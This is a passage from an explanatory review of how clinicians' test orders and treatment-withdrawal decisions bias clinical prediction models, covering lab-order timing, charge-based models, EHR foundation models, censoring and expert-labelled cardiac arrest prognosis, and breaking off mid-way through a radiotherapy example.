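Asthma stood out because doctors know that it should not protect anyone from pneumonia. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for such patterns automatically. Their method relies on doctors' habit of starting a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. The underlying risk presumably changes smoothly as the measurement rises, so a sudden drop in deaths at a round number suggests that treatment began there.

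They applied generalised additive models to the old pneumonia data and to three successive releases of MIMIC, a public database of intensive care at a Boston hospital. The newest release contributed 76,540 hospital stays. They then searched each risk curve with two statistical tests.

One test looks for jumps. Call the fitted curve f. At a possible jump, the researchers draw a straight line between the neighbouring points on the curve and call the smoothed version g. They then compare how well the two explain which patients died:

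T = log P(outcomes | f) − log P(outcomes | g).

A large positive T means the outcomes fit a jump better than a gradual change. The other test detects reversals. It records whether the curve is rising or falling at each point, then locates the switch with changepoint detection, a method for finding where a sequence's statistical properties change. The researchers kept only peaks, where risk rises and then falls, because a valley usually just marks the healthy range between dangerously low and dangerously high values. They refitted the models on 100 random resamples of the patients to see which features were stable.

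In the newest MIMIC data, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, even though creatinine accumulates in the blood as the kidneys fail. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. In all three MIMIC releases, patients with sodium levels above 155 mEq/L, a severe excess, were also less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Treatment with water and electrolytes increased at around 150.

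The match between changes in risk and treatment is good evidence that care helped to shape the curves, but it doesn't prove it. Someone on long-term dialysis may live for years with a creatinine of 8, while a sudden rise to 4 can mean that several organs are failing, so some of the fall in risk could reflect differences between patients rather than treatment. The jump test also favours finding jumps, because it compares a fitted curve with a line that wasn't fitted to the data. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can create apparent jumps and that only prospective studies could establish what causes them.

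The change over time is harder to explain by biology alone. In the oldest MIMIC release, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, increased from 20 to 35 mg/dL. In later releases most of that rise disappeared, probably because treatment had improved. A developer who used the old curve to estimate the danger of a level of 35 would have been estimating the danger under that period's care.

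### Learning from the order without the result

In the pneumonia data, urea was coded as zero for patients who hadn't had it measured, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. Doctors had probably skipped the test because those patients looked well.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how often the mere presence of an order for a laboratory test predicts survival. They studied 272 types of test in 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Most of the other 22 seem to have been ordered for healthier people having routine check-ups.

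They then compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last such test) predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests. The hour is informative because doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient. Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those whose count was abnormally low at 4 pm and 91.4% of those whose count was abnormally high at that hour.

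Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting, such as whether the patient was a hospital inpatient or visiting a clinic, explained some but not all of the effect of the hour. Each of their models also used only one type of test plus basic demographics. Timing might add much less to a model whose inputs already include dozens of other measurements and the fact that the patient is in intensive care.

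In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could predict patient risk from little besides clinicians' actions. They used hospital charges, the itemised record behind a patient's bill. A charge can show that someone ordered a troponin test, which detects heart muscle damage, but not the result. The data covered 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals and contained no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. The models received the charges from the first calendar day of each stay, along with demographics and basic facts about the admission.

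The researchers compared the results with the best figures from a published study that had used full electronic records from two hospitals:

| Outcome | AUC from charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charge models did this with far less information about each patient. *Behind the paper*, the researchers' summary, reports an average of 120 features, compared with 217,000 for the full-record models. A patient admitted at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of charges, while the benchmark used 24 hours of data. But the charge models were trained on about 200 times as many hospital stays.

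The result shows that a high AUC is poor evidence that a model has learned physiology. A model can rank patients well by detecting what their doctors already suspect, in which case its predictions give those doctors little new information and may even mislead them. For example, if a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor can rule the condition out, but a model that relies on the order may still predict a high risk.

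How close the two kinds of model are depends on how one reads the AUC. The charge model's AUC of 0.89 means that, when one patient in a pair died and the other survived, it ranked the survivor as the higher risk 11% of the time. For the model using the fuller record, with an AUC of 0.95, the figure is 5%. The charge model therefore made ranking errors more than twice as often in predicting deaths, and the fuller record may well have added important information. The patients and hospitals also differed, which can change an AUC even when two models are equally good.

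Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the full-record models used the same information, since one model could rely on orders and another on blood pressure. Orders themselves partly reflect physiology. Doctors put patients on ventilators because the patients can't breathe, so a bill indirectly records a good deal about their condition. The study doesn't show whether the doctors' suspicions were right, or whether acting on them changed who died.

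Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also found that a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than one trained on all patients. They took this as a sign that the models depend on a doctor having already made the diagnosis, because the same order means different things in different illnesses. That is plausible, but the specialised model could also do better because heart attacks have their own physiology.

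### Why hospital records alone cannot separate the two

It would be useful to measure how much of a trained model's accuracy comes from physiology and how much from clinicians' decisions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically, without using patient data, that two natural ways of doing this fail in general.

One approach is to separate the information in a laboratory test's result from the information in the decision to order it. This is difficult for patients who never had the test. Their blood contains lactate, for example, but a lactate value exists only if someone draws blood and runs the assay. Shahin and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary missing data, where a value existed but was lost.

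When a test was not done, developers often enter a code such as −1 because the software needs a value in the empty cell. That code records exactly when doctors decided not to test. Any standard method of dividing predictive information among the columns will then credit the "lactate" column with whatever the doctor's suspicion predicted, even if the measured values add nothing. Filling the cell with an estimate does not fully solve the problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model built to fill in missing results, and acknowledges that the pattern of testing was still partly accessible to the prediction model after this step.

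The other option is to reason about the lactate levels that untested patients actually had. If doctors order the test partly because they suspect a high level, the tested patients are not representative of the rest. The same difficulty arose in the 100-patient example, where the records were consistent with any value of q. In a small example by Shahin and colleagues, two different assumptions about untested patients fitted all the records. The test order and its result together carried 0.247 bits of information about the outcome under one assumption and 0.556 bits under the other.

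The second approach compares how well a model predicts at different hospitals, because biology is presumably the same everywhere while clinicians' habits differ. Shahin and colleagues show that neither success nor failure across hospitals proves whether the model has learned biology or habits.

In their worked example, two hospitals use a model that flags patients as high-risk. In both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of the others do. The flag catches 90% of sepsis cases and wrongly marks 10% of the other patients. The only difference is that 30% of patients have sepsis at the first hospital and 70% at the second.

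For every 100 patients at the first hospital, the model flags 27 who have sepsis and 7 who do not. On average, 23 of those 34 die (67.6%). At the second hospital, it flags 63 who have sepsis and 3 who do not, and 51 of those 66 die (77.3%). Sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, but the death rate among flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points higher at the second because a smaller share of them are false alarms.

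Another explanation fits the records of flags and deaths exactly as well: the flag is always right, and the second hospital gives worse care. Under the first explanation, moving a patient from one hospital to the other would not change the patient's risk of death. Under the second, moving a high-risk patient from the first hospital to the second would raise that risk by 9.6 percentage points. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would be enough to detect the gap in their death rates, but flags and deaths alone could not show which explanation is true, however many patients were included.

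This weakens the suggestion by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues that models need retraining at each new hospital because doctors behave differently while physiology stays much the same. Differences in behaviour could be the reason, but a different mix of patients would also make retraining necessary.

Agreement between hospitals is not conclusive either, because two hospitals can treat patients differently and still record the same death rate. For example, half of the flagged patients at each hospital might have some unrecorded trait. At one hospital, 40% of patients with the trait die, as do 60% of those without it. At the other, the figures are reversed because the hospitals treat the two groups differently. Both hospitals record a death rate of 50%, so the model passes the test. Shahin and colleagues concede that such exact cancellation is not typical. Repeated agreement across many hospitals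 is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model has learned physiology rather than clinicians' behaviour.

For prognosis, habits that hospitals share are probably a greater worry than habits that differ between them. If two hospitals withdraw treatment equally readily from similar patients, a model tested at both will look reliable even if it has learned clinicians' behaviour rather than physiology.

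Testing every patient would remove one part of the problem, and many intensive care units already come close with basic blood panels. When everyone has a result, there is no −1, and the decision to test carries no information. But a different mix of patients could still produce the 9.6-point gap. To rule that out, hospitals would need to give every patient a test that captures all the physiology that matters for the outcome. In the example, a perfect sepsis test would reveal the sepsis rates of 30% and 70%, and show that death rates among patients with sepsis were identical.

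Two imperfect tests would also be enough if their mistakes are independent, their accuracy is the same at both hospitals, and the hospitals have different proportions of sick patients. The proof assumes that every patient is either sick or not sick. Researchers cannot confirm these conditions from the records, but laboratory scientists can at least study how accurate a test is. Even without universal testing, a separate estimate of the model's error rate would help. In the example, a difference in patients can explain the whole gap only if the flag is wrong at least 6.3% of the time.

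Shahin and colleagues mostly assume that ordering a test doesn't change the outcome. In practice, though, a high lactate result may prompt treatment that saves the patient, and they acknowledge that the problem then takes a different form. Testing every patient also can't show what would have happened under different care. If a patient's life support was stopped on day two, a complete set of blood results doesn't show whether that patient would have woken on day five.

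### Models that generate whole records

Newer models predict the patient's entire record instead of a single label. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method. Developers turn each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, which represent events such as a blood result, a prescription or a procedure. They train the model to predict the next token, as a language model does with text. To estimate a patient's risk of death, they use the model to generate many possible continuations of the record and calculate the share that end in death.

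Doctors' orders are tokens too, so the model has to forecast care along with disease. In simplified form,

P(death | history) = Σ P(care | history) × P(death | care, history),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of care. The first factor is the treatment policy of the hospitals in the training data. A model that reproduced the 100-patient example faithfully would stop treatment in about 80 of every 100 simulated futures and report a 4% chance of recovery.

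Developers know that the records mix physiology with clinicians' behaviour. *EHR2Path* (2025) acknowledges that its model's signal combines changes in the patient with the hospital's habits of measurement and documentation. A review, *Medical world models* (2026), adds access to care and clinician behaviour. More data won't necessarily help, because a larger sample of the same kind of record contains the same mixture. This applies even to Comet, the family of models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), which was trained on records from 118 million patients.

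Few studies have tested whether these models can separate the effect of a treatment from the reason for ordering it. The most informative so far is by Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*. They trained a model on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts and simulated 50 futures for each test patient. The model's average AUC across 19 prediction tasks was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional setups trained specifically for those tasks.

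The model did better than its rival on five tasks, four of which depend heavily on staff decisions: ordering a scan, starting ventilation, ending ventilation, and discharging a patient from intensive care. The fifth was predicting low blood pressure, and the model did worse than its rival at predicting death. This pattern fits a model that is particularly good at predicting the care patients receive, although the differences were small, at most 0.036.

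Lyu and colleagues then inserted orders into patients' records to see how the simulated futures changed. For patients with high potassium, an order for insulin, which lowers potassium, added 1.8 percentage points to the predicted chance that the next reading would be back below a set limit. An order for potassium chloride, which should raise potassium, added 1.3 points. The researchers compared a correct treatment with its opposite in four situations, and the opposite treatment did not worsen the forecast in any of them. For patients with low blood pressure, the correct drug, norepinephrine, also made the predicted pressure slightly worse.

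This is probably because the model treats an order as a sign of the patient's condition. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is not recovering, so in the records the drug is associated with low pressure. A doctor who orders potassium chloride after a high potassium reading may not have believed the reading, for instance because blood cells had burst in the sample. The next result would then be normal, and the model would have learned to predict a drop in potassium after the drug, as if the drug had caused it, when the order actually reflected the doctor's disbelief.

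The model had still learned some pharmacology. Insulin raised the predicted risk of low blood sugar by 3.1 points, while the other drugs tested in that situation raised it by at most 0.6. A stomach drug that should not affect the measurements barely changed their predicted values. Doctors seldom order a drug for its side effects, so an order is little evidence of whether the patient was already likely to have them, which makes the drug's own effect easier to learn.

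A conventional model given the same history made a larger mistake, predicting that insulin would reduce the chance of an acceptable potassium reading by 11 percentage points. The mistakes therefore seem to come mainly from the records, not from the newer design.

The most worrying result for prognosis is that Lyu and colleagues' model predicted little effect of treatment on deaths. In a large trial, the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated Covid patients by about a third. When Lyu and colleagues imitated that trial with their model, the predicted reduction was about 5%, with a margin of error that included no effect. Across this and a second imitated trial, no single order changed the predicted chance of death by more than 2.5 percentage points. Some of the shortfall may come from differences between the trial and the imitation, such as the lack of Covid test results in the model's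 data. But a doctor who used the model to compare treatments could easily conclude that nothing anyone did would change whether a patient died. None of the experiments involved withdrawing life support.

### Language models

There is even less evidence about large language models. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) tests a popular technique in which the model is given the notes and outcomes of similar past patients before it estimates a new patient's prognosis. The model predicted death more often when more of the example patients had died. If some of those patients died because their treatment was stopped, the technique could let those past decisions influence a new patient's prognosis without training the model on them.

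Some language models now learn to predict both care and outcomes. The tasks in *EHR-R1* (2025) include using the same sequence of events to suggest a patient's next order and to predict whether that patient will die in hospital. Inserting opposite treatments, as Lyu and colleagues did, would be one way to test whether such a model distinguishes what clinicians do from what happens to patients.

Lyu and colleagues hope that adding clinical notes to their model will help it separate a treatment's effect from the reason for giving it, since notes record part of the doctor's reasoning. But a note may also say that the doctor expects the patient to die, and the model's prognosis could then reflect the belief it is supposed to check independently.

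## The same patients with different labels: controlled comparisons of models

Researchers can test how much labels matter by training several models on the same patients and changing only how each model handles unknown outcomes. The main experiments use data from comatose cardiac arrest patients, most of them from the Pittsburgh centre whose cases the expert panel reviewed.

Shen and colleagues' data show how much this choice can matter. About 390 of their 2,497 patients had myoclonus, or involuntary muscle jerks, on early examination. The outcome under continued treatment is known for only 41 of them, 5 of whom recovered. The other 349 died after doctors withdrew treatment, or of organ failure or another arrest. Dropping those 349 gives a recovery rate of 12%, while counting them all as failures gives 1.3%, close to the 1% threshold that doctors often use when deciding whether to continue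 treatment.

### Censoring patients when treatment stops

Medical researchers often lose track of patients partway through a study. If a patient moves abroad six months after an operation, the researchers know that she survived for six months but not what happened next. In a method called censoring, statisticians use what they know and treat the rest as unknown. A researcher can also censor the record of a patient whose life support stops on day three, by recording that the patient had not woken by then and treating the rest as unknown.

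Suppose 100 patients arrive in a coma and 20 wake by day three. Doctors then withdraw treatment from 40 of the remaining 80. Of the 40 who stay on treatment, 10 wake and 30 die of other causes.

- Counting the 40 withdrawals as failures to wake gives 30 in 100, or 30%.
- Dropping the 40 gives 30 in 60, or 50%.
- Censoring them gives 40%. A quarter of the patients still under observation woke after day three, and a quarter of 80 is 20, which adds to the 20 who woke earlier.

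If doctors had picked the 40 patients by lottery, 40% would be the right answer. Dropping those 40 would still be wrong, because the 20 early wakers were never in the lottery and so make up too large a share of the remaining patients.

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared censoring with the usual practice in 1,254 comatose patients from Pittsburgh and Birmingham, Alabama, of whom 29% woke. Their time-to-awakening model was a Cox regression, which has this general form:

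rate of waking at time t = h(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Here h(t) is a curve over time that all patients share, the x's are a patient's characteristics and test results, and the b's are weights. The method finds the weights by comparing each person who woke with everyone who was still in a coma and under observation at that moment. A patient whose treatment stopped at hour 76 is therefore included in every comparison up to hour 76 and none afterwards. The other model, a logistic regression with a yes-or-no label, counted the same patient as having failed to wake.

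The researchers also estimated each patient's chance of having treatment withdrawn for neurological reasons. For patients with a higher chance, the logistic model predicted systematically worse outcomes than the Cox model, as one would expect if the logistic model had partly learned to predict withdrawal. The Cox model also ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.93 on held-out Pittsburgh patients and 0.83 in Alabama.

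The size of the effect is hard to judge. Before comparing the two sets of predictions, the researchers rescaled them to the same average, so the result concerns a patient's position relative to other patients, not a gap in percentage points. The models also differed in more than their labels, since only the Cox model used the time of waking. Because nobody knows who would have woken, the comparison can't show which model was closer to the truth. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues conclude only that censoring may reduce bias.

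Censoring gives the right answer if, among patients with the same predictors, those whose treatment stopped at a given hour would otherwise have been as likely to wake later as those who stayed on treatment. In the example, that means 10 of the 40 would have woken. If doctors had instead stopped treatment for the 40 worst cases, none of whom could have woken, the true rate would be 30%, and censoring would overestimate it.

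There is good reason to suspect an error in that direction, because the model's predictors came from early in the hospital stay, while the Pittsburgh doctors who withdrew treatment for neurological reasons had typically watched the patient for about three days. What they saw in that time could have influenced their decision without appearing in the model. Censoring does at least compare patients who were still unconscious at the same hour, unlike the matching in the Korean and Italian comparison. It helps little with patients whose signs are so bad that nobody like them stays on treatment, because there is no one to compare them with.

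Shen, Elmer and Chen (2023), in *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data*, developed a related method using 922 patients. A patient who is brain-dead has not disappeared from view, because the researchers know that this patient will never wake. Their models therefore distinguish three events, whichever comes first: waking, withdrawal of treatment, and death from another cause. The 432 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew all enter the training data. But predicting withdrawal would only show doctors how their predecessors had decided, so the final prediction leaves it out:

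chance of waking by time t = W(t) / (W + D).

W(t) is the predicted chance that the patient wakes by time t, W is the chance of ever waking, and D is the chance of dying from another cause. In the 100-patient example, W and D are both 30%, so the formula puts the chance of ever waking at 50%, the same result as dropping the 40. Applied to the real cohort's totals of 271 patients who woke and 189 who died of other causes, the formula gives 59%, twice the share who woke. This figure describes patients whose treatment is never stopped. That group includes everyone who woke before a decision was needed, so the figure can be higher than the chance of waking would be if doctors kept treating everybody.

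Using early records, the same study's models predicted waking fairly well, with a concordance index (a measure similar to the AUC) of 0.80 to 0.88, but reached only 0.61 to 0.74 for withdrawal. Much of what leads to a withdrawal therefore seems to be missing from the data. Censoring is fairly safe if the missing part is mostly chance but biased if it is mostly what doctors notice at the bedside, and we can't tell which from the records.

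### Ten ways to label the same patients

Schoeffer and colleagues kept the same learning method and changed only the labels. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,676 patients. The outcome was known for 1,026, and the paper describes the other 1,650 as all having died after withdrawal, as does the abstract of the expert review. Three expert estimates were available for 1,428 patients.

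The simplest method is to drop the patients with unknown outcomes, which assumes that those outcomes are missing at random.

A developer can also reweight the remaining patients with inverse probability weighting, which worked for simulated brain injury patients when recorded characteristics explained the doctors' decisions. The method also requires every kind of patient to have a reasonable chance of staying on treatment. Schoeffer and colleagues say their data meet neither condition. Some decisions depended on what families told the doctors, and some patients had such clear signs of brain damage that they had almost no chance of staying on treatment.

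Another option is to label all the unknown outcomes "no recovery", which assumes that every withdrawal was right. That assumption makes little sense for a model meant to improve on doctors' decisions.

Nearest-neighbour imputation copies the label of the most similar patient whose outcome is known. It relies on there being a close enough match, and on the recorded columns including the characteristics that matter for recovery.

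The other methods use the experts' estimates. A developer can include all three estimates for each patient, average them, or take the highest. Averaging can be misleading if the experts disagree about what predicts recovery, because the average may be a view none of them holds. Taking the highest assumes that the most hopeful expert is right. A developer can also use only the patients whom all three experts put on the same side of the 1% threshold, which assumes that experts are right when they agree.

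| How the model handled unknown outcomes | AUC on known outcomes | Unknown cases predicted at 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Drop them and reweight the rest | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume withdrawal was right | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use every expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the experts' average | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most hopeful expert | 0.926 | 0.6% |
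| Use cases where experts agree | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Use cases where experts agree on 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

AUC alone gives a developer no reason to prefer any of these models. But if doctors withdrew treatment from everyone with a predicted chance of 1% or less, they would stop treating more than half of these patients with one model and almost none with another.

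The AUCs are so similar partly because the test included only patients with known outcomes, and all ten models had learned from the same labels for such patients. The patients in the test had either recovered or done badly despite full treatment, so they probably included few of the borderline cases in which the labelling method would matter most.

Reweighting also made little difference. A random forest already makes separate predictions for different kinds of patients, so changing how much each kind counts has a limited effect. If no patients of a given kind stayed on treatment, reweighting cannot make up for the missing data.

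For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The model trained on the most hopeful expert's estimates gave one patient more than a 70% chance, while the nearest-neighbour model gave less than 5%. For another patient, the nearest-neighbour model gave the higher chance. The models' predictions also differed more for these patients than for those with known outcomes, so ordinary variation between models trained on the same data does not fully explain the differences.

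The models also ranked some patients differently, so their disagreements don't come only from one model predicting lower chances of recovery for everyone. For 74 patients, at least one model ranked the patient in the bottom third for recovery while another ranked the same patient in the top third. These patients were under 5% of the group, so the models' rankings agreed much more closely than their predicted chances of recovery.

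### How the coding of expert answers matters

The experts chose a range, such as "1 to 5%", but a model needs a single number. Schoeffer and colleagues used the top of each range, so "up to 1%" became 1% and "1 to 5%" became 5%. Taken literally, this rule would turn "over 50%" into a 100% chance of recovery.

If two experts say "up to 1%" and the third says "1 to 5%", their average is 2.3% when each range is coded at its top, 1.3% at its midpoint, and 0.3% at its bottom, which is below the threshold. With coding at the top, a patient is coded at exactly 1% even if all three experts say "up to 1%". A random forest averages the labels of similar patients, so a single higher estimate among them can push the prediction above the threshold.

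This helps explain an odd result in the table. The experts were mostly pessimistic, and for 36% of the panel's cases every expert put the chance at the bottom of the scale. Yet the model trained on their average predicted 1% or less for only 6.9% of patients, far fewer than the model that ignored the experts and dropped the unknown cases. When the developer added only the cases that all three experts placed at 1% or less, 43.9% of predictions were that low. Adding the just over 200 cases that all three placed above 1% lowered the share to 10.9%. The exact share of predictions at or below 1% is therefore a poor guide to how hopeful the experts were.

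The coding can't explain most of the sharp conflicts, though, because 202 of the 323 were between two models that used no expert estimates. In those cases, the model built on the assumption that withdrawal was right predicted 1% or less, and the nearest-neighbour model predicted more than 10%. The first model conflicted this sharply with the one trained on the experts' average in only 9 cases. Those two models differ greatly in how many patients fall just above or below 1%, but they seldom differ on whether a patient has a substantial chance.

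*Label indeterminacy* occurs in law as well as medicine. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) applied nine methods of filling in labels to cases from the European Court of Human Rights and also found that the choice of method changed the models' predictions, including for fairly ordinary cases.

### Fitting known outcomes and expert opinion together

Shen and colleagues built a model that lets the developer decide how much the expert estimates count. Of their 2,497 patients, 1,068 had a known outcome, and 726 of those recovered. For each of the other 1,429, the researchers averaged the expert estimates. Their neural network learned by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the training data. This loss has two parts:

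loss = L(known) + λ × L(experts).

For patients with known outcomes, the loss is −log p if the patient recovered and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted chance of recovery. A confident wrong prediction therefore produces a large loss. The researchers could also multiply the loss for patients who did not recover by a weight, ω, to give poor outcomes more influence on the model. L(known) is the weighted average of these losses. L(experts) is the average of (p − e)² over the uncertain patients, where e is the experts' average estimate. If λ is zero, the experts' estimates have no effect on the model, and a larger λ pulls its predictions closer to those estimates.

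The researchers trained 42 versions with different values of ω and λ. For patients with known outcomes, they measured the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with recovery counted as 1 and no recovery as 0. A lower Brier score is better. If a patient recovers, a prediction of 90% gives a squared difference of 0.01, and a prediction of 10% gives 0.81. For the uncertain patients, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average. The table compares three of the neural networks with two XGBoost models, which are based on decision trees.

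| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, uncertain patients dropped | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, trained on experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, uncertain patients dropped (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate use of experts (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
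| Neural network, strong use of experts (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The neural networks rank patients about equally well, so the AUC barely changes from the first network to the last. But the gap from the experts falls from 41 percentage points to about 5, and the Brier score more than triples.

Predicting 68%, the recovery rate among patients with known outcomes, for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.218. Both neural networks that used expert estimates did worse than that, even though they ranked patients well. A score of 0.407 is about what a model would get if it predicted a 23% chance of recovery for everyone who recovered and 0% for everyone who did not.

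The experts' estimates are not the only cause. The last two networks also had a higher ω, which lowers predictions without any expert input. If a share r of identical patients recover, the prediction that minimises the loss on known outcomes is

r / (r + ω(1 − r)).

With r at 68%, this gives 68% when ω is 1, 21% when ω is 8, and 6% when ω is 32. The table therefore overstates how much expert labels worsen predictions. The XGBoost models had no such weight, and their Brier score rose only from 0.120 to 0.173.

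Some of that rise is probably not a fault. Suppose ten patients look identical in the data. Four have known outcomes, and three of those recovered. The experts give each of the other six a 5% chance of recovering with continued treatment. If the experts are right, 3.3 of the ten would recover with continued treatment, so the best prediction for the next such patient is 33%. That prediction scores badly on both measures because it is far below the 75% recorded among the four and far above the 5% estimated for the six. But it is still the right prediction, because nobody knows in advance which group a new patient will end up in.

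This argument doesn't justify the last network's predictions if they were around a 23% chance of recovery for patients who recovered and close to zero for the rest. In the whole cohort, 29% of patients recovered, so predictions that low would be too pessimistic even if every uncertain patient was bound to die.

Shen and colleagues also used random forests to rerun the ten methods from the earlier comparison. The AUCs were again similar, from 0.849 to 0.869, but the Brier score on known outcomes was 0.124 when they dropped the uncertain patients and 0.196 when they assumed that none of those patients could have recovered. The ten methods are therefore hard to tell apart by AUC alone. Their Brier scores differ more but don't show which method is best, because a score measured on patients with known outcomes favours models fitted only to such patients.

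### Why dropping patients can make a model too hopeful

On uncertain patients, the predictions of the neural network trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts' average by about 41 percentage points, mostly because they were higher. This implies that the network gave those patients an average chance of recovery of roughly 40% or more, far above the earlier estimates of 11% from a generous reading of the expert review and 17 to 18% from the comparison with Korean and Italian patients. Both estimates are uncertain, but an average prediction of 40% is very likely too high.

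The reason is that removing the uncertain patients leaves mostly patients who recovered. In this cohort, 68% of patients with known outcomes recovered, because people who wake always have a known outcome while most of those who die do not. Only 9% of the patients who recovered had lost brainstem reflexes when they arrived, compared with 67% of the uncertain patients. A model with the right predictors can adjust for such differences, but Shen and colleagues deliberately used only a few early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, with no brain scans or EEG. An uncertain patient's data could therefore closely resemble those of someone who had recovered.

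More detailed records seem to reduce the problem. The model that Schoeffer and colleagues trained only on known outcomes had data from daily examinations and prognostic tests, and it gave 30.1% of the unknown cases a chance of 1% or less. Even so, it gave a chance above 10% to 111 patients who had received 1% or less from the model that assumed withdrawal was right.

False hope also does harm. Families may agree to weeks of intensive care because of an estimate that reflects which patients were left in the data, and some patients may survive with severe disability they would not have wanted.

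### Present beliefs in expert labels

Expert estimates are a compromise between dropping the uncertain patients and counting them all as failures, but they also put clinicians' current beliefs back into the training data. In the rerun of the ten methods, the XGBoost model trained on the experts' average was further from that average on uncertain patients (0.164) than the model that assumed none of them could have recovered (0.140). The same was true for both of the other learning methods tested.

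This probably happened because patients who recovered raise the predictions for uncertain patients who look similar. Labelling every uncertain patient zero counteracts that effect more strongly than labelling them 3% or 8% does. Most of the experts' estimates were close to zero, so a very pessimistic model can agree closely with them without having learned what distinguishes one patient from another. The neural network that relied most heavily on the experts gave predictions bunched towards the bottom of the scale even for the 225 patients whom every expert had placed above 1%.

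Judging a model by its agreement with experts also can't reveal a mistake they share. If the whole panel underestimated how well patients with myoclonus would do, the model with the best score would too, and a doctor who consulted it would take its prediction as independent support for the same mistake. In Elmer and colleagues' review, the experts' median rating of their own certainty was "very certain".

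The label can also depend on who reviewed the case. One expert gave a lower estimate than the group's median in 9 of 12 cases, and averaged one step lower on the seven-step scale across that expert's cases. Two others tended to give estimates more than a step higher than the median. Leaving out these three experts did not significantly change the panel's overall results, but with only about three opinions per patient, one unusual reviewer can change an individual label considerably.

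Expert labels have two advantages over recorded deaths. They can reflect scans and chart details that a model's predictors leave out. The experts also stated their beliefs explicitly, as probabilities, so a later panel can revise them when better evidence appears, whereas a recorded death doesn't show that a belief was involved. But Shen and colleagues don't propose that every hospital collect such estimates, because doing so takes too much work.

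Even without a panel, a developer can train several models with different labels and see where their predictions differ. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend testing each model on known outcomes, then comparing the models' predictions for patients whose outcomes are unknown. They also recommend reporting how the labels were made. Finally, they suggest telling doctors how much a prediction depends on these labeling choices, or predicting something that does not require unknowable labels.

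A doctor who saw predictions of both 5% and 70% for the same patient would know not to rely on either. But the range depends on which methods the developer includes. Nearly all the cases where one model predicted 1% or less and another more than 50% involved nearest-neighbour imputation. A developer who thought that method implausible could leave it out and report much closer agreement. Agreement also does not prove that the models are right, since they may all lack examples of similar patients who stayed on treatment.

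## Theory and simulation of models that guide treatment

None of the models in those comparisons influenced a patient's care. Once doctors act on a model, its predictions change the outcomes that go into the records, so its measured accuracy depends partly on what the doctors do. Researchers have studied this mainly through mathematics and simulation, which let them work out how the same patients would fare with and without the model.

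Van Amsterdam and colleagues ask when a model can harm patients without losing accuracy. They study the simplest case in which this can happen, a hospital whose model predicts an outcome from a single yes-or-no feature. In the past the hospital gave a treatment either to every patient or to none. It now treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" defines a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it, and as harmful if some group of patients then does worse than under the old policy. King and Mertens used "self-fulfilling" for a prediction that brings about its own outcome, which is not quite the same. If a hospital starts treating patients who were already likely to live, and the treatment saves more of them, the AUC rises without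 harm to anyone.

### A radiotherapy example

In van Amsterdam and colleagues' hypothetical case, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving less of it, and the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the hospital has stopped treating the only patients who benefited.

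Some illustrative numbers show what happens to the AUC. Take 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones.

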